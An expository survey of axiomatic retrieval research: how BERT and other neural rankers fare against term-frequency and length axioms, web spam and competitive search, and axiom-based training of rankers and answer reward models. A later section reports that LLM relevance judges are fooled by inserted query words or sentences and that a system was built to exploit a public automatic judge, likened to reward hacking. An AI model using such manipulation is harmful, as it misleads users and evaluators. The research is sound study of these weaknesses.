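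They tested nine axioms, adding LNC1, TP (how close together the query words are) and STMC1 to STMC3 (words with related meanings). The last two columns give the share of cases that each ranker ordered as the axiom requires. The column before them gives the share in which the axiom's order matched the human relevance judgments, which could be checked only in cases that included a relevant document.

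| Axiom | The test favours | Cases with a relevant document | Axiom matches judgments | Query likelihood | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | more query words | 1,416 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| TFC2 | diminishing returns | 17 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| M-TDC | rarer query words | 11 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| LNC1 | fewer non-query words | 138,399 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LNC2 | no penalty for copying | – | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
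| TP | query words close together | 20,559 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| STMC1 | words related to the query | 19,666 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| STMC2 | exact matches over related words | 70,829 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| STMC3 | more query words, despite less related text | 1,626 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

DistilBERT scored within 0.02 of chance (0.5) on five of the nine axioms. Câmara and Hauff had expected it to do well on the three axioms about meaning, because it was far better than query likelihood at finding relevant documents that share few words with the query. They suggest it fell short because their tests measured similarity with fixed word vectors, whereas BERT represents a word differently in each context.

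The STMC3 test is also flawed because it almost reverses the original rule. The original favours a document that replaces one repetition of a query word with a word related to another query word. The paper's version favours the document with more query words, even though the rest of the other document is closer in meaning to the query. This helps to explain why query likelihood, which matches only exact words, did well on the test.

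### Should a duplicated document keep its score?

The most extreme result is for LNC2, which requires that a document joined to copies of itself score no lower than the original. The paper's text gives DistilBERT's success rate as 6%, but its table gives 0.00. *Bert Axioms*, Câmara's page for the code, gives 0.0003, or about two of the 7,452 cases, which agrees with the table.

DistilBERT scored a duplicated document lower than the original almost every time. Câmara and Hauff argue that this may be sensible, because the duplicate contains nothing new and so shouldn't score higher. But LNC2 allows equal scores, which would also satisfy their objection. Defending a lower score requires the stronger claim that repetition makes a document worse. Many readers would agree with that claim, and Rennings and colleagues expected that only spam would fit the axiom's description in a real collection.

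A duplicated article can stand in for the long documents the axiom was meant to protect if a formula uses only word counts, because the counts are identical. A network that takes word order into account can tell the two apart, so its scores for duplicates reveal little about how it treats long articles that don't repeat themselves. DistilBERT had also seen no such duplicates in training. In the earlier experiment, adding duplicates to the training data raised the LNC2 score of all four networks, though none reached 0.5.

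### Problems with the tests

Câmara and Hauff concluded that the existing axioms are unsuitable for analysing BERT and that different ones are needed, but their own figures suggest that the tests are partly at fault.

LNC1 is the clearest case, because query likelihood provably satisfies it yet scored 0.50. The original axiom compares two documents that differ by a single extra word. Câmara and Hauff describe their version as unchanged, but even a large web collection would hardly contain 14.5 million such pairs, so they probably loosened it. They may also have counted most pairs twice, once in each order. The 100 results for one query form 4,950 pairs, so the roughly 1,560 test queries yield 7.7 million. If the 14.5 million cases come from those queries, most pairs must appear in both orders, and such a pair always gives one success and one failure. That would explain why query likelihood,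 DistilBERT and the human judgments all score 0.50, though this is an inference from the published counts. Whatever the cause, query likelihood satisfies the axiom and still fails the test half the time, so the test can't show that DistilBERT breaks the axiom.

A ranker with a perfect score on the proximity test would have contradicted the human judgments in 82% of the cases with a relevant document, so failing that test was no disadvantage on these queries. The 0.82 for M-TDC is based on nine cases out of 11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 98%.

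The 0.29 for TFC2 represents five cases out of 17. It is also hard to interpret because TFC2 compares the gaps between three scores. If relevance counts as 1 or 0 and only one of the three documents is relevant, the rule holds only when that document is the middle one, which would happen by chance a third of the time.

TFC1 is a more serious problem for DistilBERT. The rule matched people's judgments in 91% of cases and query likelihood followed it almost perfectly, but DistilBERT scored only 0.61. However, only 1,416 of the 119,690 cases (1.2%) included a relevant document. nDCG depends only on how high the relevant documents rank, so a ranker can order the documents in the other 98.8% either way without lowering its nDCG. DistilBERT was likewise trained to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, not to sort the irrelevant ones. Its score on the 1,416 cases alone would be more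 informative, but Câmara and Hauff don't report it.

Real documents also differ in more than one respect. For the query "what causes bridge corrosion", one article might list repair contracts and mention "bridge corrosion" eight times, while another of the same length mentions it five times and explains how road salt attacks steel. Under the loosened TFC1, the list of contracts should rank higher. A ranker that puts the explanation first breaks the rule on this pair, although it might still score the explanation higher if the phrase appeared a sixth time.

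### Changing one thing at a time

*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) used more controlled tests. Some compared documents matched exactly on one property, such as length, and others compared a text with an edited version of it. Each pair scores +1 if the ranker clearly prefers the document with more of the tested property (or the edited one), −1 if it clearly prefers the other, and 0 if the difference is too small to be likely to change a ranking. These scores are averaged, so a result of −1 or +1 means a consistent preference. The study used 43 queries, each with about 215 passages that people had graded for relevance, which was enough for many comparisons.

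| Comparison | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More query words, equal length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| More relevant, same query-word counts | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.41 |
| Longer, same query-word counts | −0.14 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Relevant passage with its words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.66 | −0.85 |
| Relevant passage with an irrelevant sentence added | −0.18 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Relevant passage replaced by the query itself | +0.99 | +0.96 | +0.27 |

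When passages are the same length, BM25 always follows TFC1, as its formula implies, and BERT usually does. BERT's average of +0.54 means that it clearly preferred the passage with fewer query words in at most 23% of pairs, whereas DistilBERT violated the loosened TFC1 in 39%.

The second row helps to explain how a ranker can follow the axioms less closely and still rank better. When two passages contain the same query words equally often, BM25 can't identify the more relevant one, but BERT and T5 often can. Shuffling the words in a relevant passage sharply lowers the score they give it, so they rely partly on word order, which none of the seven constraints covers.

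The last two rows show behaviour that is harder to defend. BERT and T5 tended to score a relevant passage higher after MacAvaney and colleagues added a sentence from an irrelevant one. This violates LNC1, and the axiom is surely right here, since the added sentence doesn't help the reader. BERT also nearly always preferred a bare copy of the query to a relevant passage. That may suit someone looking for a page by its title, but not someone who wants an answer. BM25 has the same fault, and the seven constraints don't rule it out.

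Adding terms chosen to match likely queries raised scores under BM25 but often lowered them under BERT and T5. The networks also differed from each other. For CNN articles, BERT tended slightly to score the summary above the full text (+0.16), while T5 tended strongly to score the full text higher (−0.64). BERT's results therefore can't be assumed to hold for neural rankers in general.

### Counting words inside the network

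Other researchers looked inside the networks for the calculations that the axioms describe. An early example, *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* (Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant, 2020), studied a ranker that compares each query word with each document word. The paper concluded that the ranker captures how important a word is and relies on exact matches for important words, even if it doesn't formally satisfy the traditional axioms.

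Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, used activation patching, which can show that a part of a network affects the score. They studied TAS-B, a ranker with 72 attention heads, components that pass information between the words of a text. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two versions of a document, one with "snowfall" added at the end and the other with the filler word "a" instead. They ran the network on both and stored its internal values, then reran it on the filler version with one head's output replaced by that head's stored output from the "snowfall" version. If the score rises towards that of the "snowfall" version, the head carries information about the extra word.

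Four attention heads together recovered the whole difference in score. Two in the early layers mainly connected the added word with its other occurrences in the document, as a mechanism for counting repetitions would. The four heads had a strong effect on the documents that ranked highest for a query and almost none on those that ranked lowest, so the extra occurrence seems to strengthen other signs of relevance rather than add a fixed amount to the score. Chen and colleagues selected the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, on which the added word changed scores most, so the experiment shows that TAS-B has such a mechanism but not how often it determines a ranking.

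They also found that the design of a test can change its result. For some queries, adding a word at the start of a document raised the score more than adding it at the end, perhaps because the training documents began with their titles. Choosing the word at random can also make a test unreliable, since adding "the" may have little effect where adding "Wellesley" has a large one.

In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu repeated the experiment. They corrected an error in the code that had put the filler word in the wrong place, and found three important heads instead of four. They also added the same query word repeatedly. Another copy lowered the score, violating TFC1, in about 8% of cases when one copy had already been added and in about 39% when ten had. They removed those cases before testing TFC2, so their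 finding that the network's behaviour agrees with TFC2 applies only where TFC1 held. The failures at ten copies may not be a fault, because a text that ends with the same word ten times looks like spam and probably resembles nothing in the training data.

*Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traces more of the calculation in a cross-encoder, a network that reads the query and document together. It identifies 13 heads that match query words with the same or related words in the document. For most of these heads, the first occurrence has a large effect and later ones add little, as in BM25's damped count. The network stores something close to IDF in its table of word vectors. When Lu and colleagues edited this value to make one query word count as rarer, documents that repeated the word generally scored higher. Four heads later in the network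 appear to combine the matches with these IDF-like weights.

To check this account, they fitted a simple linear formula, built from the match strengths and stored weights, to the network's scores on 12 collections. Its median correlation with those scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. Part of that advantage comes from the fitting, since they didn't fit BM25 to the network. The formula also ranked worse than the network, with a mean nDCG over the top ten of 0.451 compared with 0.510, so it leaves out something useful. BM25 scored 0.527 on these lists, which contained only BM25's top ten results for each query.

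Lu and colleagues argue that the problem is testing axioms one at a time, because a network combines several signals and one can outweigh another. The controlled tests support this, since BERT follows TFC1 more often when length is exactly equal. But this doesn't explain every violation. When an irrelevant sentence raises a passage's score, no better match elsewhere in the text explains the increase. Combining the axioms also hasn't produced a good account of neural rankers so far. Völske and colleagues used 20 of them and achieved only limited fidelity.

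### Language models as rerankers

Search systems can now also use a general-purpose language model to reorder results. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) gave three such models 345 sets of eight news articles. The query was the first sentence of an editor's summary, and they told the models to rank the articles by relevance alone. They measured agreement with BM25 by Kendall's τ, the share of article pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

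The value was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, so the models ordered about 60%, 66% and 70% of the pairs the same way as BM25. Each model's top three articles together contained a smaller share of the query's words than BM25's top three, by 5 to 9 percentage points. Llama's top five articles overlapped less with one another in wording than BM25's top five did, and GPT-5-mini's overlapped slightly more.

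These figures show a difference from BM25 but not which ranking is better, because nobody had judged how relevant each article was to the query. In a second experiment, which did have relevance judgments, Arat and Sefer compared GPT-5.4-mini with a cross-encoder on 123 queries. On average, 74% of the language model's top three passages were relevant, against 69% for the cross-encoder, yet the two lists typically shared only about one passage in three. Two rankers can both do well while choosing mostly different texts, so agreement with a known formula is a poor measure of quality.

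Good performance on one benchmark also does not guarantee it elsewhere. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) compared 22 reranking methods and found that those based on language models excelled on familiar queries but were inconsistent on new ones. Controlled edits could help here because they need no relevance judgments. For example, a tester could add an unrelated sentence to one of the eight articles and ask GPT-5-mini for the ranking again to see whether the padded article rises.

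## Keyword stuffing and other writing aimed at the ranking function, 1990s to 2026

Testers edit documents to find out how a ranking function behaves, and authors can make the same edits to move up in the results. The axioms apply the same way whatever the motive. They treat a document's words as evidence of its topic, which is reasonable if authors write for readers without regard to how a search engine will score them. An author who repeats "corrosion" 20 times because search engines count words makes the document look more relevant without adding any information about corrosion.

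Two of the seven constraints require a ranking function to reward keyword stuffing. TFC1 does so for pages of equal length, and TF-LNC does so even when the added words make the page longer. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, argue that the term frequency axiom doesn't suit collections whose authors compete for rank, because extra occurrences of a term may be deliberate. They expect that the axiomatic approach as a whole would need considerable changes.

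### What 20 extra words are worth under BM25

Suppose a 100-word page, in a collection where that is the average length, contains a query word once, and its author adds 20 more copies. In the common version of BM25 that includes the factor (k₁ + 1), with k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the word's weight before multiplying by IDF changes as follows:

$$\frac{2.2\times 1}{1.2+1}=1.00\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{2.2\times 21}{1.2\,(0.25+0.75\times 1.2)+21}=2.06$$

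The raw count has risen 21-fold, but the weight has only about doubled. Some early formulas used the word's share of the text instead of a damped count, and that share has risen more than 17-fold.

| Occurrences | Page length | BM25 weight | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 101 | 1.37 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 104 | 1.76 | 0.048 |
| 21 | 120 | 2.06 | 0.175 |
| 101 | 200 | 2.16 | 0.505 |

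The BM25 weight cannot exceed 2.2, and the last 80 copies in the table add less than 0.1. The diminishing returns that TFC2 requires therefore limit the attack.

They don't remove it, because a page only has to beat its competitors. With the earlier IDF weights of 3.18 for "bridge" and 5.28 for "corrosion", an ordinary 100-word page that uses each word three times scores 13.3 for the query "bridge corrosion". A page that uses each word once scores 17.3 after 20 more copies of each are added. To match that, the ordinary page would need to use each word 17 times, and the two words together would make up about a third of its text.

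Spammers can also try to match many different queries with one page. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes "dumping", which fills a page with unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary. Dumping works best for rare words because few relevant pages compete for them. BM25+ would make it more effective, since a 25,000-word list that included "bridge" and "corrosion" once each would score as high as the long report in the earlier example.

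### Links, link farms and spam filters

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define web spam as any deliberate action meant to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value warrants. They note that stuffing the body of a page with keywords is almost as old as search engines. Spammers also filled the meta tags, which describe a page but are hidden from readers. Search engines responded by giving those tags little weight or ignoring them.

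In the late 1990s, search engines began using links as evidence for ranking pages. PageRank, described in 1998, scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from important pages. Links are harder to fake than words because authors can't freely edit other people's websites. But spammers built link farms, groups of their own pages that all link to the page they want to promote, and these became common as domains and hosting got cheaper. PageRank has no counterpart to BM25's limit on how much a single word can add to a page's score, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina conclude that "more is better" applies to links too.

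A 2003 survey divided 31 million websites into 20 bands by PageRank and sampled 50 from each. Of the 748 sites that the researchers could classify, 18% were spam. This figure is not an estimate for the whole web, because the bands were sampled equally even though the top one held 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. Nearly 20% of the sample from the second-highest band was spam, as was almost half of the samples from the ninth and tenth. These shares are rough, since each band had fewer than 40 classified sites on average, but they show that link evidence did not keep spam out of the upper ranks.

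Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010), in *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, measured how much spam harmed retrieval in ClueWeb09, a collection of about a billion web pages, half of them in English. They checked 756 top-ten results from 67 trial queries and judged 81% to be spam, using a broad definition that included junk pages unlikely to be relevant to any query.

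Their filter recorded which four-character sequences occurred in a page, ignoring the query and the word counts, and learned from examples which ones indicated spam. For one set of examples, they ran 1,000 popular searches with plain query likelihood and labelled the top ten results of each as spam without looking at them. A filter trained on these labels, with pages from a web directory as good examples, could tell a spam page from a non-spam page 88% of the time. In its usual form, query likelihood satisfies nearly all of the seven constraints, yet its top results for popular queries were reliable examples of spam.

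Cormack and colleagues then combined three such filters and removed the pages most likely to be spam from the results of 37 systems that took part in TREC 2009. The table gives the estimated share of relevant pages among the first ten results.

| System | No filter | Worst 50% of pages removed | Worst 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain query likelihood | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Best system without a filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
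| Best system with a filter | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| System that returned only Wikipedia pages | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

After filtering removed 70% of the pages, every system improved except the one that used only Wikipedia. Query likelihood, with its formula unchanged, went from last place to a score above the best unfiltered system. Few changes to a ranking formula have had effects this large. The systems' scores before and after filtering had a correlation of only 0.09, so the original comparison had mostly measured how much spam each system let through.

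Most defences have added signals, filters and rules around the ranking function. *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* (Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It presents relevance estimates designed for manipulated documents, which substantially outperformed standard ones. The older approach continues. According to *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026), Google extended its spam guidelines in October 2026 to another category of spam that users post on other people's sites, which points to more manual penalties.

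### Fifty-two students competing for first place

Search engine optimisation (SEO) includes spam, but many authors seek a higher rank through legitimate rewriting. The effects of SEO are hard to study on the open web, where pages, queries and ranking functions all change at once. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, therefore organised a competition among 52 students. It covered 31 queries, such as "used car parts", and ran for eight rounds. Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words for three queries, against four or five rivals per query. After each round, students saw the ranking and their rivals' texts and could revise their own. High ranks earned extra exam credit.

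The students didn't know the ranking function, which combined 25 features, including BM25. Five crowd workers checked each text for keyword stuffing. If at least four of them judged it stuffed, the text had a 50% chance of dropping one place in the ranking.

Students who lost mostly imitated the winners. Over several rounds, their texts became more like those of earlier winners in their share of query words, variety of vocabulary and use of stop words. Raifer and colleagues trained a classifier on these changes alone, without information about the ranking function. In rounds with a new winner, it correctly predicted whether previous losers' new texts would win or lose 88% of the time, compared with 75% for predicting that every text would lose. Adding query words helped even when the previous winner hadn't used them.

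Game theory can explain the imitation. Suppose the score depends only on how often a text uses the query word, and that it rises up to some unknown number of uses and then falls, which violates TFC1. If a text with six uses beats one with two, the peak must be above two. The loser can therefore improve only by using the word more often, so moving towards six might help. Raifer and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium in which losers move towards the last winner and winners leave their texts alone. Their actual ranking function had no single peak, but the students behaved as if it did.

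The share of relevant texts and the quality of the rankings both fell over the eight rounds. Raifer and colleagues attribute this partly to SEO, but from the second round they also changed the ranking to penalise texts that resembled a relevant example given to every competitor. Some students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. The experiment can't separate the effect of this penalty from that of the competition.

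### Whether rankings settle

First place in the students' competition changed hands often, and most students held it for no more than three rounds in a row. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018) notes that rankings can change rapidly even after edits that a reader would hardly notice.

A search engine could try to discourage harmful revisions by changing how it ranks documents. The traditional principle is to sort them by their probability of relevance, which serves users well when the collection is fixed. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved that this principle can serve users less well when authors respond to the ranking. Suppose one page covers both a popular subject and a rare one, and pages devoted entirely to the popular subject outrank it. Its author may delete the part on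 the rare subject, leaving the collection with nothing on that subject. In some cases, adding randomness to the ranking served users better overall.

Diversification, which means showing more varied results, also reduces imitation, but it can keep authors revising. A page's score then depends on the pages ranked above it, so one author's revision can change what is best for the others. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analysed two common methods and found quite a few cases in which no stable state exists. They then showed how to design diverse rankings that guarantee one. Their model assumes that authors know the ranking function and compete for a single query, which few web authors do.

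Imitation lets the search engine influence what people write. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, studied how it could use this influence to change a collection in chosen ways. Language models can now take the authors' place. *RLRF* (2025), short for "reinforcement learning from ranker feedback", describes training them on a ranking function's responses. The trained models outperformed models given only a few examples, which earlier work had found to match human authors in a single round. A language model trained this way is in the same position as a policy trained on a reward model's scores.

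### Relevance judges misled by query words

Language models are also increasingly replacing people in judging relevance, because they are much cheaper. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with three prompts on 4,222 passages that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as people agree with each other on which passages are relevant.

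They were also more lenient. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 labeled 53% of passages relevant, while the assessors labeled 33% relevant. The passages it wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

Alaofi and colleagues therefore ran a perturbation test, inserting a query into nonsense passages of 100 randomly chosen words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of them perfectly relevant. TF-LNC requires such a passage to score higher once the query is inserted, but an axiom only orders texts, while a judge must also grade them, and the correct grade here is 0. The other two prompts reduced the error, and GPT-4o did well on the test. Real but irrelevant passages misled the models more often than nonsense did, though GPT-4 usually gave the real passages only a 1.

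Agreement with human judges did not reliably reveal the problem. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, it had a correlation of −0.68 with error on these tests, so it accounted for less than half of the variation in error. Models given the simplest prompt agreed well with human judges but were especially easy to mislead.

A relevance judge that resists one kind of inserted text may still be vulnerable to another. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that inserted query words had little effect on two relevance judges, while inserted sentences misled them badly. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) describe a retrieval system that researchers built specifically to exploit an automatic judge whose workings were public. It came 5th under automatic judging and 28th under human judging. Balog and colleagues compare such effects to reward hacking and warn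 of a loop if developers also train rankers on the judge's labels, since the rankers would then learn its errors.

### Writing for AI answer engines

AI answer engines, such as ChatGPT with web search, write a reply and link to some of the pages they drew on. Publishers now compete for those links, and an industry advises them under the name "generative engine optimisation". *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) compares writing for these engines to packaging evidence, and recommends definitions, numbers and comparisons over keyword density. It also warns that engines differ too much for one approach to work on all of them.

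*What Gets Cited* (2026) identifies 11 properties of content with significant effects in at least four of six models. Its advice includes stating prices, keeping dates current and replacing hedged statements with claims backed by evidence. This advice resembles the principles developers write for reward models, and much of it would also help readers. However, removing hedges without adding evidence takes far less work and would not help them.

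Researchers disagree about how well such advice works. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most of the specialised methods largely ineffective, contrary to earlier reports. Traditional SEO, which moves a source higher in the list the language model reads, worked significantly better.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 468,037 citations from three engines over 90 days. In their main data set, gathered over home internet connections in the United States, they compared pages with and without commonly recommended features, first across all websites and then within the same website.

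| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data for machines | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All the differences across websites were statistically significant, but none within a website were. Websites that engines cite often for other reasons also use these features more. For example, 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had an FAQ block, compared with 23% on the least-cited quarter.

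Within a website, pages whose best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation better had 15.5% more citations. A similar improvement in a page's BM25 score for a question was associated with 1.68 times the odds that an engine would cite the page for it. But page properties explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within websites, while whether its own search retrieved a page explained 32%. These are associations rather than effects of deliberate edits, and the engines ran on small models, which Chen and Koudas accessed through APIs.

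Google has again responded with rules, and by June 2026 its spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why Google will find these rules difficult to enforce at the source.

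## From axioms that train rankers to a preference model for answers, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models*, by Corby Rosset, Bhaskar Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced a way to teach a neural ranker how its score should respond when a document is edited. The method adds query words to training documents, as web authors do when they hope to raise a page's score. In 2023, Rosset and a different group of Microsoft colleagues built a reward model for answers to questions. They again used what they called axioms to produce the training pairs, although the word's meaning had changed by then.

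### Penalising a ranker for breaking an axiom

A neural ranker usually learns from a query, a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. Training reduces the margin (hinge) loss. A network with millions of weights can fit such examples in many ways, some of which will fail on new queries. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues reasoned that a solution that also obeys the retrieval axioms is better. To steer training towards such a solution, they made an altered copy of each passage, using one of four edits chosen at random.

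| Edit | Axiom | The score should |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a random query word | TFC1 | rise |
| Delete every occurrence of one query word | TFC1 | fall |
| Insert a query word that the passage lacks | TFC3 | rise |
| Insert several random words from the vocabulary | LNC1 | fall |

They then added two terms to the loss, one for the relevant passage d⁺ and one for the irrelevant passage d⁻:

$$\begin{aligned}\ell=\;&\max\{0,\;\epsilon-[s(q,d^+)-s(q,d^-)]\}\\&+\lambda\max\{0,\;\mu-\delta\,[s(q,d^+)-s(q,\tilde d^+)]\}\\&+\lambda\max\{0,\;\mu-\delta\,[s(q,d^-)-s(q,\tilde d^-)]\}\end{aligned}$$

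Here s is the ranker's score and a tilde marks the altered copy. The sign δ is +1 if the axiom ranks the original first and −1 if it ranks the copy first. The margins are ε and μ, and λ sets the weight given to the axioms.

Suppose ε is 1, and λ and μ are both 0.25. For the query "bridge corrosion", the relevant passage scores 2.0 and the irrelevant one 0.5. The first term is zero, so ordinary training would not update the model further on this example. Suppose also that inserting "corrosion" into both passages lowers the relevant one's score to 1.9 and raises the irrelevant one's to 0.8. The second term is then 0.25 × (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.0875, and training will adjust the model to reduce it. The third term is zero because the irrelevant passage's score rose by 0.3, which is more than the margin of 0.25.

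The rules in this loss differ slightly from the 2004 rules. Inserting a query word lengthens the passage, so the first edit is closer to TF-LNC than to TFC1. Adding an irrelevant word may leave the score unchanged under LNC1, but the new loss requires the score to fall by at least μ.

### Large gains with few labels, small gains with many

Rosset, Mitra and colleagues tested the method on Conv-KNRM, a ranker that compares short phrases in the query with short phrases in the passage. They trained it on MS MARCO and averaged the scores of four separately trained networks. When they used all the training queries, the axioms raised MRR (multiplied by 100) from 26.07 to 26.94, a gain of about 3%. Results were similar on a private data set from a commercial search engine, where nDCG for the first result rose from 44.04 to 45.39 on queries weighted by how often people typed them.

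With only 10,000 training queries, the effects were much larger.

| Training on 10,000 queries | MRR × 100 |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 15.36 |
| Labels and inserted query words (TFC1) | 19.56 |
| Labels and deleted query words (TFC1) | 18.38 |
| Labels and inserted missing query words (TFC3) | 19.28 |
| Labels and inserted random words (LNC1) | 11.47 |
| Labels and all four edits | 19.95 |

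Inserting query words accounts for 4.20 of the 4.59 points gained by all four edits. With so few labels, the network had barely learned that matching words matter, and adding this one rule was enough for it to learn this. At this size, Conv-KNRM beat BM25 only with the axioms. The best settings for λ and μ were at least 0.25 on the small data sets and at most 0.1 on the large ones, so the axioms mostly made up for missing labels.

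Used alone, the length axiom cut MRR by a quarter, although few people would dispute its rule that irrelevant padding shouldn't raise a score. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues call the result curious and leave it unexplained. The network may have reduced the penalty by learning to spot random words, which is easy to do without learning anything about the query. The experiment added edits one at a time and never removed one from the full set, so it doesn't show whether the other three would do better without the length edit.

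Cheng and Fang (2020) continued this work in *Utilizing Axiomatic Perturbations to Guide Neural Ranking Models*, altering training documents according to three length axioms. For example, they added noise words to documents and gave the noisier copies a lower relevance value, according to Anand and colleagues.

In *Axiomatically Regularized Pre-training for Ad hoc Search*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) used nine rules to decide which of two machine-made queries suited a document better, and trained BERT on those decisions. They left out the original term frequency and length axioms, which they thought were too general to help a network like BERT. Before any further training on labelled queries, the resulting model's MRR over the top ten MS MARCO documents was 0.299, compared with 0.182 for ordinary BERT and 0.296 for BM25. After full training, its lead over BERT was smaller, with scores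 of 0.400 and 0.383. The early advantage didn't come from axioms alone, since one of the nine rules relies on BM25's ranking and the researchers had used labelled MS MARCO queries to learn how to combine the rules.

### Six ways to make a pair of answers

Human labels for reward models are also expensive. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), Rosset, Zheng and colleagues cite the retrieval axioms of 2004 and 2011 and the 2019 training method as precedents. They object that existing preference pairs don't include reasons and often come from a single language model. They wanted a model that could score human and machine answers on the same scale.

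"Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering" (2023) starts from principles such as truthfulness and thoroughness, drawn partly from published lists such as Claude's constitution and the rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. For each principle, the paper gives a procedure for producing two answers, one of which should be better. It calls these procedures axioms and numbers them from 0 to 5.

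| Axiom | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | Human answer with more upvotes | Human answer with fewer upvotes | 905,000 |
| 1. Relevance | Any answer to the question | Answer to a related question | 905,000 |
| 2. Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer with search results | ChatGPT's answer without them | 35,000 |
| 3. Truthfulness | Answer before corruption | Answer with corrupted facts | 50,000 |
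| 4. Relevant grounding | ChatGPT's answer from relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer from irrelevant passages only | 44,000 |
| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top answers | Answer with fewer upvotes than either | 69,000 |

The questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, except those for axiom 4, which came from MS MARCO. Axiom 0 uses votes from the sites' readers, which are noisy because an answer's position on the page affects its votes and popular answers attract more votes.

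For axiom 1, the researchers found the ten questions most similar to each question, excluding paraphrases. They drew rejected answers from the answers to these related questions, in proportion to upvotes. A rejected answer is therefore often popular and well written, so the model can't identify it by length or style and has to learn to judge by whether it fits the question. Of the six procedures, this one is the most deliberately designed to keep other things equal, as the retrieval axioms do.

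For axiom 3, ChatGPT listed the factual claims in an answer, changed some of them in a believable way and rewrote the answer. One question asks for an English equivalent of "only iron can cut iron". The corrupted answer, "it takes one to know none", is nonsense, but the original, "it takes one to know one", isn't right either, since the usual English proverb is "diamond cuts diamond". The procedure can therefore produce a pair in which one answer is worse but neither is correct. In another example, the corrupted answer says that transporting coffee pods pollutes the air "but in a good way", which is too obvious an error to test whether a model can detect subtle ones.

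For axiom 5, ChatGPT could have cheated by pasting the two top answers together. To detect this, the researchers counted the short word sequences that the combined answer C shares with each original, A and B:

$$\text{utilisation}=\frac{|C\cap A|}{|A|}+\frac{|C\cap B|}{|B|}$$

Pasting gives a value of 2 and ignoring both answers gives 0. They kept combinations between 0.35 and 1.85.

### Removing the pairs that people disagreed with

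Paid annotators then compared samples of each type of pair. They could see all the principles and could not declare a tie. Rosset and colleagues removed a type from the training data if annotators preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

| Intended winner | Intended loser | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top human answer | Worst human answer | 79.1% |
| Top human answer | Answer to a related question | 73.9% |
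| ChatGPT with search results | ChatGPT without them | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT with search results | Worst human answer | 88.8% |
| Top human answer | Corrupted answer | 61.0% |
| ChatGPT with search results | Corrupted answer | 74.5% |
| ChatGPT with relevant passages | ChatGPT with irrelevant passages | 89.0% |
| Combined answer | Top human answer | 80.3% |

The comparison that defines axiom 2 failed the check, apparently because ChatGPT could answer most of the questions without searching. The remaining pairs compare a ChatGPT answer with search results to a poor human answer or to an answer to another question. These answers differ in authorship and style as well as evidence, so the model may have learned to prefer ChatGPT's style rather than good evidence.

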